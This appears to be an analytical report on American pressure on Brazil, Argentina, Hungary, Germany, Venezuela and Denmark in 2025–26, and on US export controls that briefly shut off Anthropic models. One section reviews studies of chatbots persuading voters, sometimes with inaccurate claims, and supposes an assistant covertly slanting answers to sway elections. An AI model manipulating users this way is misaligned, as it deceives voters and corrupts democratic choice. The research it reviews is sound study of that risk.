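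Bolsonaro's allies had more success in Congress. In December 2025 both houses passed a bill that could shorten his sentence. A senior American official welcomed the vote in the lower house, which Bolsonaro's supporters dominate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Treasury lifts sanctions on Brazil Supreme Court justice* (2025). LatinNews' *Blow for Bolsonarismo as De Moraes sanctions lifted* (2025) explains that the bill was milder than the pardon his allies had first proposed. These legislators wanted to help Bolsonaro before the tariffs, so the vote isn't good evidence that American pressure worked, but it does suggest that an outside power would find partners in Congress.

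### Coffee and the price of tariffs

The United States began to back down two months after the verdict. The White House's *Modifying the Scope of Tariffs on the Government of Brazil* (2025) exempted certain farm products from the 40% duty starting 13 November and cited initial progress in talks with Lula's government. In December the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes, less than five months after imposing them. Reuters' *US lifts sanctions on Brazil judge targeted by Trump* (2025) described this as a sign of how quickly Trump had warmed to Lula. Eduardo Bolsonaro blamed the decision on a lack of unity within his own side.

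The court could convict Bolsonaro because it was independent. That independence doesn't explain why the tariffs came down, since the verdict, if anything, gave Trump a new reason to keep them.

American grocery prices explain the farm exemptions much better. Brazil supplies about a third of American coffee, and coffee in American shops cost nearly 20% more than a year earlier. Republicans had just lost state elections in which the cost of living was a major issue. The Associated Press' *Trump expands tariff relief on coffee, fruit and beef from Brazil* (2025) describes the change as part of an effort to lower consumer costs. A week earlier, the White House had begun to cut some tariffs on goods from all over the world, so negotiations with Lula are unlikely to have been the main reason.

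Grocery prices can't explain why the United States lifted its sanctions on Moraes, though, because sanctioning a judge doesn't raise food prices. It probably lifted them more for diplomatic reasons, or because the trial was over and the sanctions had failed.

Market size also mattered because it limited how much Brazil stood to lose by refusing. In 2024 Brazil sold the United States about $40 billion of goods, a little under 2% of its annual output, and sold more than twice as much to China. The 2025 tariffs did little damage to the Brazilian economy as a whole, according to the economist Monica de Bolle in the Inter-American Dialogue's *USTR Announces Tariff Decision on Brazil* (2026). Costa Rica, which sends nearly half of its goods exports to the United States, would have had a harder decision.

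American institutions helped as well. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, including those on Brazil, as FBC News' *US imposes new 25% tariffs on Brazil, expands exemptions list* reports. In July the administration imposed a 25% tariff on Brazil under a different law. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) justified it with complaints about digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, deforestation and other matters, but did not list Bolsonaro's trial.

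Hallam (2026) wrote in *US slaps 25% tariffs on Brazil with election looming* that the new tariff would cover most US imports from Brazil, but de Bolle calculates that it does not apply to almost 66% of Brazil's exports to the United States. The exports it does cover would be worth about $14 billion a year at 2024 levels, or 0.6% of Brazilian output. The Inter-American Dialogue says the exemptions show where American consumers and industries depend on Brazil. It also found companies negotiating separately to protect their own supplies.

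American voters who were angry about prices and an American court that was willing to rule against the president therefore helped protect Brazil. A group that answered to neither could have kept the tariffs on coffee, especially if AI had made Americans too rich to notice the price. Brazil's court might still have reached the same verdict, but the tariffs would have hurt the country more.

### Brazil votes

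Lula campaigned on defending Brazilian sovereignty against American pressure. *Lula beats Bolsonaro to win Brazil presidential election* (Falconer, 2026) reports that he called Flávio Bolsonaro "Trump's candidate" and accused Trump of wanting to colonise Brazil. Lula lost the first round 45.2% to 47% but won the runoff on 25 October 51.8% to 48.2%. *Lula wins the strangest Brazilian election in decades* (Ribeiro, 2026) notes that no candidate in Brazil had ever come from behind in this way.

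The evidence that Trump's tariffs won the election for Lula is mixed. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in its account of Stargardter's investigation, reports that Brazilian analysts think the tariffs raised support for Lula's government in the polls. But Lula trailed in nearly every major poll between the two rounds, months after the latest tariff took effect. Pollsters mentioned in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump says Lula's win rigged while opposition recognizes win* attributed his win to high turnout and a better social media campaign. Nearly half the voters chose Flávio Bolsonaro despite what Lula said about him and Washington.

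Lula won by 4.4 million votes, so he would have lost if about 2.2 million of his voters had switched sides. That is 1.8% of the vote, well below the average effect of three points that Levin found. If American help for the Bolsonaros worked as well as the average intervention, Lula would have won by about ten points without it. If it backfired and moved two points of the vote to Lula, he would otherwise have lost. The result is consistent with both possibilities, and we can't observe the same election without tariffs.

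Brazil's institutions did better after the vote. Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede because the Supreme Court had extended voting by two hours, and Trump said the vote looked like "another rigged election". But an analysis of electoral records found that Brazilians cast fewer than 35,000 votes in the extra time, less than 1% of Lula's margin. Bolsonaro's party recognised the result the next day, though it wanted answers about the extension. Many foreign leaders congratulated Lula. Trump called the vote a disgrace on 29 October and had still not recognised the result, according to The Rio Times' *Trump Calls Brazil Vote a Disgrace* (2026).

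A foreign president's claim of election fraud needs somebody inside the country to act on it. In January 2023, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília. In 2026 the party leadership wouldn't support another attempt, perhaps partly because it had seen what happened to those who took part in 2023.

The Brazilian currency fell 8.1% against the dollar the day after the vote, its biggest one-day fall since 2002. Investors had bet on a Bolsonaro win and worried about Lula's spending, so the fall wasn't American punishment. It would still have hurt a country that needed to borrow dollars that week.

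### Three other elections

Americans also supported favoured parties in Germany, Argentina and Hungary. They offered very different things.

| Election | American support | Result for the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, February 2025 | Endorsement by Elon Musk; criticism of rival parties by Vice President JD Vance | Second place with 20.8%; stayed in opposition |
| Argentina, October 2025 | $20 billion credit line from the Treasury; Trump's threat to withdraw help | First place with about 41% |
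| Hungary, April 2026 | Trump's endorsement and promise of economic help; visit by Vance | Lost office after 16 years |
| Brazil, October 2026 | Tariffs and sanctions; no formal endorsement | Lost the runoff with 48.2% |

Musk, soon to be an adviser to Trump's government, wrote on 20 December 2024 that only the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) could save the country. He later interviewed its leader, Alice Weidel, on his social network and spoke by video at a campaign rally. In Munich, nine days before the election, Vance attacked the other parties' refusal to work with the AfD. Neither man promised Germans money or threatened to take any away.

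The AfD polled at about 19% before Musk endorsed it and won 20.8% of the vote. But on the evening of the endorsement, a man drove a car into a Christmas market in Magdeburg, killing six people, and two more attacks followed before the election. All three suspects were immigrants, and the AfD campaigned mainly against immigration, so polls cannot separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the attacks. Even if the endorsement accounted for the party's entire gain, the AfD would still have come second without it and stayed out of government.

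Small effects can still matter in a system like Germany's. The left-wing populist party BSW, which competed with the AfD for some of the same voters, missed the 5% threshold for seats by fewer than 10,000 votes. If it had won seats, the two parties that formed the government would have had no majority. Musk may have had no influence on this, but a foreign campaign wouldn't need to shift the vote by three points to change who could govern Germany. The winner, Friedrich Merz, said on election night that he wanted Europe to become independent of the United States step by step.

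The Trump administration gave Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, more support than it gave the AfD. In November 2025 Trump exempted Hungary from American sanctions on Russian oil and gas for a year. Orbán said Trump had also agreed to a financial "shield" for Hungary, but Trump later denied promising one. In the last week of Hungary's election campaign, Vance appeared with Orbán in Budapest, and Trump offered to use American economic power to help Hungary. Péter Magyar's opposition Tisza party still won by more than ten points and took two-thirds of the seats.

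Orbán's defeat doesn't show that American support had no effect, because an average-sized effect couldn't have saved him. Tisza had led in most independent polls for over a year, and many Hungarians were angry about prices and corruption. Orbán had spent 16 years bending the courts, the media and the electoral rules in his favour, but those rules helped give Magyar his large majority once he was ahead. Hungary is good evidence that voters can remove an entrenched leader whom Washington supports, at least while officials still count the votes honestly.

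### What $20 billion bought in Argentina

In September 2025, the party of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, lost an election in the province of Buenos Aires to the Peronists, the main opposition, by about 14 points. Investors then sold pesos, and the central bank spent scarce dollars to defend the currency. If the peso had collapsed before the national midterm elections on 26 October, prices would have jumped just as people voted.

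The American Treasury promised Argentina a $20 billion credit line to exchange pesos for dollars, and also bought pesos. On 14 October Trump met Milei at the White House and said the United States wouldn't be generous if he lost. Argentine bonds and shares fell. Twelve days later Milei's party won about 41% nationally, compared with about 32% for the main Peronist alliance. It even came first in the province of Buenos Aires, by less than a percentage point.

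This is the best case for the view that money works, but the September and October elections also differed in other ways. The September vote chose provincial legislators, so Peronist mayors had strong local reasons to get people to the polls. In October, some voters may have turned out because the September result had made a Peronist comeback look possible. If three points had moved from Milei's party to the Peronists, his party would still have led nationally but would have lost the province.

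The Treasury's money could have influenced the election in two ways. It may have steadied the peso, so that voters judged Milei on a month without a crisis. Or Trump's threat may have convinced them that voting against Milei would bring a crisis, which gave them a reason to vote against their own preference. An election is poor protection against either, since it is sensible for voters who fear for their savings to consider the lender's wishes.

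Argentina's dependence made the threat serious. The credit line was worth about 3% of Argentina's annual output but less than 0.1% of America's, so Washington could withdraw it with little harm to itself. Argentina had already drawn on a similar line from China, and its largest creditor was the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has the most votes. Hungarians had an alternative that Argentines lacked. The European Union had frozen billions of euros meant for Hungary over corruption and the rule of law, and Magyar promised to get them released, so voting against Trump's candidate could bring money in.

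Four elections are far too few to prove that financial dependence determines whether American support helps a candidate win. Milei was also more popular than Orbán and only halfway through his term. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if financial dependence mattered. American support coincided with victory in the one country of the four that urgently needed dollars and couldn't get enough of them elsewhere. A country whose banks and hospitals couldn't run without American AI might be in a similar position at every election, even without a currency crisis.

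### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Foreign governments have usually had to reach voters through local newspapers and parties. In an ISSF roundtable on O'Rourke's book, one contributor noted that modern technology has made election meddling easier, though analysts disagree about whether it works. Researchers have since measured how well AI can persuade individual voters.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. The researchers chose the candidate at random and measured participants' preferences on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters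 about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles in 2025, the models moved opposing voters by around ten points.

The models' persuasive effect was smaller in the United States than in Canada and Poland, perhaps because most Americans had firm opinions of Trump. It was still several times larger than the effects of video advertisements in earlier elections. The models persuaded mainly by making factual claims and citing evidence, though some of the claims were wrong.

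*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it well raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a percentage point. The most persuasive combination moved opinions by about 16 points on average, but around 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. A month later, roughly 40% of the effect of conversations with one of the models remained.

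These numbers give a rough estimate of what a campaign would have needed in Brazil, where a shift of 1.8 points would have reversed the result. Suppose each conversation moves a voter by ten points, as in Canada and Poland, and 40% of that effect lasts until election day. The campaign would then have to reach 45% of voters, because 0.45 × 10 × 0.4 = 1.8. With the American effect of 3.9 points, the campaign would fall short even if it reached every voter, since 3.9 × 0.4 is about 1.6. The calculation treats a point on an opinion scale as a point of the vote, which probably overstates the chatbot's effect, and assumes the other side has no chatbots.

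Getting people to talk to the chatbot is the hard part. Lin and Hackenburg could pay participants, but most voters won't spend ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot run by someone they don't know. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) took this into account in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In two experiments with about 10,400 people, they found chatbots roughly as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. They estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but thought traditional methods were much easier to expand.

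At those American prices, persuading 2.2 million Brazilians would cost between $106 million and $163 million. That is less than 1% of the credit line for Argentina, so a government that could reach enough people could afford it. A company whose assistant people already used for homework and tax returns would reach them, and could slant the assistant's answers without starting a conversation about politics. None of these experiments tested such slanting. They mostly tested single conversations, while an assistant could influence the same person for years.

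The participants also had no reason to think that a foreign government was behind the arguments. Lula built much of his campaign on opposing American interference, and a Brazilian who learned that Washington had trained a chatbot to help Flávio Bolsonaro might well have voted for Lula out of annoyance. The danger is greater if nobody finds out. Most of the covert operations O'Rourke studied didn't stay secret, but they involved hundreds of people who could reveal them.

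### Evidence that would change the picture

So far, courts and elections have held up reasonably well in countries that could withstand the consequences of refusing American demands. That optimistic assessment could be overturned if researchers gave a persuasive AI assistant to randomly chosen towns and compared their votes with those of other towns. A lasting shift of three percentage points would mean that an AI supplier could secretly sway elections everywhere at once, rather than one at a time as the great powers in Levin's study did.

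It would also be a warning sign if a high court in a country as large as Brazil dropped a strong case soon after an American threat, without a convincing legal reason. Pressure over territory, as with Greenland, is different because the United States could use armed force.

The pessimistic half of the answer depends heavily on Argentina. The case that American money swung the election there would mostly disappear if good polling from the province of Buenos Aires showed that voters had returned to Milei before the US Treasury announced its help on 24 September. It would be much stronger if the polling showed that they returned only after Trump's threat of 14 October.

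## Does democracy or alliance protect small states from military pressure?

In January 2026, American troops seized the president of Venezuela, an autocracy with no ally that would fight for it, in his own capital. That month the United States also refused to rule out force against Denmark, a democracy and NATO member. President Trump wanted Denmark to give up Greenland, its self-governing Arctic territory. By the end of the year, Washington controlled Venezuela's oil money, while Greenland still belonged to the Danish kingdom. Democracy and alliance could explain the different outcomes, but the two countries also differed in their trading partners, their support in Congress and what Washington wanted from them.

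### Two and a half hours in Caracas

Defense One's *How 'Absolute Resolve' harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026) reports the account that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave of the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January. Intelligence teams had spent months learning where Maduro lived, how he travelled and what he ate. More than 150 aircraft took off from about 20 bases and warships. Air strikes, supported by American cyber and space units, disabled Venezuela's air defences, and Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have" for a blackout across most of Caracas. Helicopters landed at Maduro's compound at 2:01 a.m. and were back over the sea with him and his wife about two and a half hours later.

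Venezuelan fire hit one aircraft, which kept flying, and no American died. Venezuela's defence ministry counted 83 dead, according to a Guardian report summarised in AInauten's *US military used Anthropic’s AI model Claude in Venezuela raid, report says*. The European Union asylum agency's *Aftermath of US intervention* lists 32 Cuban military personnel among the dead.

The administration's lawyers treated the raid as an arrest, since American prosecutors had charged Maduro with narco-terrorism in 2020. In a Justice Department opinion dated 23 December, they argued that the operation "does not rise to the level of war in a constitutional sense", so Trump didn't need Congress's approval. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, reads the opinion as also arguing that the operation was consistent with international law. Bloomberg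 Government's commentary *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* criticizes the lawyers for never making that case. According to KEYT, the lawyers added that the force had to be proportionate to an arrest, and that they had not concluded that the threat from Maduro would justify attacking Venezuela itself.

This argument depends on an indictment, which American prosecutors can obtain without asking any foreign court. It could be used against an elected leader as well as a dictator. An elected leader would probably be safer in an American court, but that protection would depend partly on the American president, who decides which foreign leaders to recognise. After American troops captured Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1990, judges denied him a head of state's immunity partly because the United States had never recognised him as Panama's leader.

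Congress learned of the Venezuelan raid after it happened. According to Semafor's *How Trump kept Republicans behind his Maduro campaign*, cabinet members had briefed sceptical Republicans 23 times in four months, and only two Republican senators had voted to restrain the campaign. Within a week of the raid, five Republicans voted with the Democrats to take up a resolution against further military action. Trump attacked them publicly, two of them changed sides, and the Senate dismissed the resolution 51 to 50.

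It is unclear how much AI contributed. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story that the military had used Anthropic's Claude through the data company Palantir, but Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Two sources told Axios the same thing. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) adds that AI reportedly helped select bombing targets in Caracas, while Anthropic said it could not comment on any specific operation. Caine credited rehearsals, pilots and intelligence agencies and didn't mention AI. It seems likely that the military used Claude somehow, but nobody has shown that without it the raid would have failed or Americans would have died.

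### The same party under new supervision

Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with Trump's support, although she was under American sanctions for corruption. Trump warned that she could "pay a very big price" if she refused to do what Washington thought necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro* (2026). The State Department had called Edmundo González the rightful winner of Venezuela's 2024 election, but he and the opposition leader María Corina Machado remained in exile. Trump said Machado lacked the support to lead the country, but in a survey that the consultancy APCO cites, 67% of respondents preferred her in a free election and 25% preferred Rodríguez.

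Washington got a lot from Rodríguez. The Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026) lists control of Venezuela's oil sales and the proceeds, weaker Venezuelan ties with Cuba and Iran, and help with an operation that killed a gang leader. Venezuela's legislature also passed laws opening oil and mining to foreign investors. The government released more than 800 political prisoners by May, though a local human rights group still counted 382 in custody in August.

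Venezuela's oil money goes into accounts that the American government controls. *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry* (Vigil, 2026) estimates that oil worth about $8 billion passed through this system in its first four months. To get its share, Venezuela agreed to send the State Department a monthly budget request. In July Trump reportedly said that the United States had collected more than $13 billion, which is about 12% of Venezuela's annual GDP.

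So the United States gained control without replacing the political system. It removed the president but kept his party, his interior minister and most of the security apparatus. This was probably easier than building a new government, because Rodríguez could already give orders to ministries and police, and she had just seen her predecessor removed. The East India Company kept Indian princes on their thrones for similar reasons.

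An elected president might have accepted the same terms. Machado supported American military action against Maduro, and in the survey 62% of Venezuelans approved of American control over the oil payments. But she would have had to answer to voters if they changed their minds, and American officials seem to have considered this. In December, White House officials warned Machado not to disturb American oil deals, according to The Rio Times' *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (2026). A Pentagon office holds 35% of the biggest venture.

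Supporters of the raid can point out that Maduro had jailed opponents, rigged elections and presided over an economic collapse, and that 72% of Venezuelans in the survey thought the country was moving in a positive direction. They would have a stronger case if Washington had set a date for elections. Rodríguez passed the constitution's 180-day limit for an acting president in early July, and the United States lifted its sanctions on her without requiring an electoral timetable. In November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a vote would "ideally" take place in 2027 (The Rio Times, *Rubio Eyes Venezuela Election in 2027*, 2026). A few days later Trump said the United States was totally in charge of Venezuela and gave no date for a vote (Mendoza, *Trump Says US Is in Charge of Venezuela*, 2026).

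### Five days in January

Trump had wanted Greenland for years. In mid-January, Danish and Greenlandic officials went to the White House but made no progress. Greenland had offered more military and commercial access, but Trump insisted on owning the island. That week, several European countries sent troops to Greenland at Denmark's request. Officials said the troops were there to train and to show that Europe took Arctic security seriously, not to resist an American invasion.

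On 17 January Trump announced tariffs on eight countries that had sent troops to Greenland: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Finland. The rate would be 10% from 1 February and 25% from 1 June, until the parties agreed on the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland" (Ma, 2026, *Trump launches trade war against NATO after European countries sent troops*).

President Emmanuel Macron of France said Europeans would respond together if Trump went ahead with the tariffs. Six of the eight countries belong to the European Union, which sets tariffs for all 27 of its members, so a trade dispute with Denmark involved a market of about 450 million people. The EU also had tariffs on €93 billion of American goods left over from a dispute in 2025, which it had suspended only until early February. Denmark warned that an American attack on Greenland would in effect end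 NATO. Two Republicans in Congress, Representative Don Bacon and Senator Thom Tillis, publicly criticised the tariff threat.

American stocks fell on Tuesday 20 January. The next day, Trump met NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, in Davos and dropped the tariffs. He said they had "the framework of a future deal", but gave few details. CFR's *Trump Claims Greenland Compromise* (2026) reports that stocks then recovered part of their losses, and that EU leaders went ahead with a summit on how to handle such threats.

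The market fall is a plausible cause of the withdrawal because it came just before, but Trump could also have been responding to Rutte's proposal, the Republican criticism or the prospect of European tariffs, which all came in the same few days. Fear of losing a battle is a much less likely cause. Greenland has about 57,000 people and no army, and the United States already has a base there. The visiting troops couldn't have held the island, though an American commander would have had to capture or kill soldiers from allied countries to take it. Their presence may have made an invasion less attractive, but it also gave Trump a grievance, which he mentioned when he announced his tariffs.

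### What Denmark gave up

Negotiations lasted until September, when Trump and the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers signed an agreement. The signed text, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and recognises Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It does not give the United States the "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland" that Trump claimed, as quoted in CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026).

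Denmark still conceded a lot. The United States may expand its existing base at Pituffik and open new ones at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) describes several other terms. Washington gets a say over sensitive foreign investments, and countries outside NATO can't set up military facilities unless all three governments agree. If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take over the existing defence obligations. The agreement has no expiry date, and the parties can amend it only by mutual consent.

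The article on further bases could cause trouble. It says the United States "may establish additional defense areas" and the parties will settle "implementation details" by mutual agreement. If they haven't agreed after 90 days, the dispute goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, but the article doesn't say what happens if the ministers disagree. A future American government could argue that Denmark may object to details such as a base's fences and runways, but not to the base itself.

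Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November, with 16 of its 31 members voting in favour, none against and seven abstaining. Opposition leader Pele Broberg argued that an independent Greenland would get too little out of the deal. Denmark's parliament ratified the agreement unanimously on 19 November (Jacobsen and Little, 2026, *Denmark ratifies Trump deal over Greenland, hoping to end conflict*).

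It is hard to tell how much of this Trump got by threatening tariffs, because a 1951 treaty already gave the United States broad military rights in Greenland, and Greenland had offered wider access before the threat. The veto over other countries' bases and the conditions on independence matter more, because they bind Greenlanders who haven't yet decided what kind of state they want. Denmark kept its territory and could still refuse the main American demand, so it wasn't subordinate in the way Venezuela was. But Greenland's voters, who are a tiny minority in the Danish kingdom, will bear some of the consequences.

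### More explanations than cases

The main differences between the cases are these:

| | Venezuela | Greenland |
|---|---|---|
| Political system | Autocracy whose leader had probably lost the last election | Democracy, in both Denmark and Greenland |
| Alliance | None that would fight for it | NATO, through Denmark |
| Military difficulty | A defended capital; no American deaths | Few defenders, some of them from allied armies |
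| Economic retaliation | Hardly any possible | EU tariffs likely; American stocks fell |
| Congress | Republicans mostly supportive | Some Republicans openly critical |
| American public | About a third approved of the operation | Fewer than a fifth approved of trying to acquire it |
| American demand | Cooperation on oil, drugs and foreign ties | Ownership of the territory |
| Result by December 2026 | Old ruling party, under American control of oil money | Danish sovereignty, with permanent American military rights |

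The figures for public opinion come from Reuters/Ipsos polls that January, in which hardly anyone thought taking Greenland by force was a good idea.

Military difficulty doesn't explain why the two cases ended differently, because Greenland would have been easier to capture than a president in a defended compound. That leaves six differences, any of which could have mattered alone or together with others, and we can't tell from two cases which were responsible. To isolate the effect of democracy, a researcher would need two countries that faced the same American demand and had similar allies, trade and resources but different political systems.

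The factors also influence each other. Republicans objected to pressure on Denmark partly because it was an ally, and investors worried about Greenland partly because Europe could retaliate. Denmark's democracy may have made these protections possible, since the EU admits only democracies. It also meant Washington couldn't present Denmark's prime minister as a usurper, whereas many governments that disliked the raid on Caracas also thought Maduro had stolen an election.

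Democracy didn't stop Trump from threatening Denmark or putting tariffs on Brazil. Bloomberg Government's *Maduro Capture Shows Limits of Congress's Role* (2026) notes that he also suggested military action against Colombia, another democracy. NATO didn't prevent the threat against Denmark either. The alliance protected Denmark mainly because Americans would lose it if they attacked.

I think both cases are best explained by Washington going as far as it could without serious consequences. It took Venezuela's president because hardly anyone could punish the United States for it. In Greenland it settled for bases and a say over investment because annexation would have damaged NATO and trade with Europe. The United States did not try to govern the population in either place. If so, Denmark's democracy mattered to the extent that it added to the consequences Washington would face, for instance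 by winning Denmark sympathy in Congress.

The American war with Iran later in 2026 is consistent with this. Iran could hit back, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, acknowledged four American deaths in an early briefing, which Iran Watch reproduces in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. The ability to kill some Americans evidently wasn't enough to deter an attack. But Iran was neither a democracy nor an American ally, so the war doesn't show which of those helped Denmark.

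### What AI could make cheaper

If the United States attacks a small state, it can lose soldiers, money and allies, and face economic retaliation and trouble at home. Better military AI would mainly reduce the losses of soldiers and money. Those losses were already low in Venezuela, and the threat of them wasn't what protected Greenland, so reducing them alone might have changed little in either case. It would make more difference to a country whose army could kill thousands of Americans but whose friends would do nothing to punish an attack.

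The United States captured a head of state in the raid on Caracas without losing any of its own people. But people flew the helicopters and entered the compound, and the shot that hit one aircraft could have brought it down, so the raid didn't show that AI could do this. Drones and robots might eventually replace those people. A president could then order a raid without risking American lives, and voters might pay less attention. For now, the American deaths in the Iran war show that even a very advanced military can't fight a capable opponent without losing people.

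**Targeting.** There is better evidence that software lets fewer people find targets. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco described an American army unit that used a system called Maven in exercises. About 20 people in the unit could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff would let the United States plan several operations at once, but it wouldn't necessarily make each one much faster. Caine said the force for Caracas was ready in early December and then waited about a month, partly for the weather. Nobody has published evidence of how much time Claude saved, if any.

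AI would probably help more with finding one person than with defeating an army, because a leader's movements leave traces in phone records, camera footage and deliveries. This could matter a great deal if the method used in Venezuela spread, since a president who believed that American troops could find him anywhere might give in without a raid. In a democracy, the threat would be less useful to the extent that a deputy could take over with the same voters and instructions from parliament, although it would still frighten the deputy.

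**Cyberattacks on command systems.** American officials said cyber units took part in the Caracas raid, but they didn't explain how much of the blackout came from hacking and how much from bombs. They also didn't attribute the blackout to AI, and it wouldn't have required AI. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, long before today's AI models existed.

Cutting off an army's commanders for long is harder. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used, but Ukraine's army kept fighting. AI can already write some working attacks on ordinary software, such as the Firefox browser. It is projected to become capable of breaking into many military networks at once and keeping them down while the defenders try to repair them. A small state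 that bought its command software from an American company would be much more exposed, since the attacker might not need to break in.

Occupying Venezuela, which has 26.9 million people, would take about 538,000 soldiers and police at twenty per thousand inhabitants. That is roughly two-fifths the size of America's active-duty military. Robots can't police a city today, but if they could do the work, they would cost about $17 billion a year at $18 an hour and about $1 billion at $1 an hour. Vigil estimates that Venezuela exported $3.7 billion of oil in April alone, so at the lower price, the oil could pay for the occupation many times over.

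By the same rule, Greenland would need an occupying force of only about 1,100 people, so robots would hardly make it easier to occupy. In Venezuela the United States avoided needing an occupying force by leaving the local police in place. This kind of control requires people who can check budgets and notice when officials cheat, and the American government doesn't seem to do this very well yet. A State Department witness told Congress in April that he didn't know how much Venezuelan money remained in the American accounts. If AI could read every payment order and many officials' messages, Washington could supervise a dozen such governments more closely than it now supervises one. I expect this to happen before robot occupation because it needs only software and access to the records, though nobody has shown that it works when officials are trying to hide things.

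The protections that probably helped Denmark would weaken if the United States pulled far ahead economically, which hasn't happened. The €93 billion of American goods on the EU's list is less than 0.4% of the $30 trillion American economy. If AI tripled American output while European demand for American goods stayed the same, that share would fall to about 0.1%. Investors might then barely react to a trade war with Europe, and a president who needed European bases less might care less about NATO.

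### A democracy without NATO

Panama comes close to being a test of democracy's value on its own, because it has free elections but largely lacks Denmark's other advantages. It abolished its army after the American invasion of 1989, it isn't in NATO or the EU, and it couldn't do much damage with tariffs. Before returning to office in January 2025, Trump refused to rule out force to regain control of the Panama Canal, which would mean taking territory, as in Greenland.

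Suppose an American government made that demand again and Panama's elected leaders refused. If American troops seized the canal and Congress did nothing, it would be hard to argue that democracy had protected Denmark. If Washington backed down even though no other country had threatened sanctions, the case for democracy would be much stronger. Researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that Washington backed down because it feared fighting would close a waterway that American trade depends on. Records of what the president's advisers said before the decision would help more than the outcome alone, especially if they showed whether anyone thought it mattered that Panama's government was elected.

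## Can Washington use access to AI as leverage over allies?

The US government could cut Panama off from American AI by sending letters to a few American companies, without the soldiers it would need to seize the Panama Canal. In June 2026 it sent one such letter, and people worldwide, including in every allied country, lost access to two of the most capable AI models for 19 days.

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against helping hackers. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

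On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026) reported that the company now needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). That night it switched both models off for everybody. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government let a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, and that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

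### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

The order didn't cover Americans. An engineer from Ohio could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, while a French colleague on a work visa could not. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both. Asking customers for passports wouldn't have solved the problem, because one American account might serve staff in a dozen countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, which pass on requests from whoever is using them.

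The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately, without consulting the public first, that a product now needs an export licence. It had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the June order and weren't legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

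It is less clear that export law covers the use of a model. When someone in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question, the answer goes to France, but the model stays on Anthropic's servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might be controlling. The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are the easiest to treat as an export. But customers never receive them, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff. The government could also treat certain answers as exports, such as instructions for a cyberattack. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify, because export controls haven't traditionally covered software that people use over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law was insufficient. Rozenshtein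 still found the government's legal case plausible on its face.

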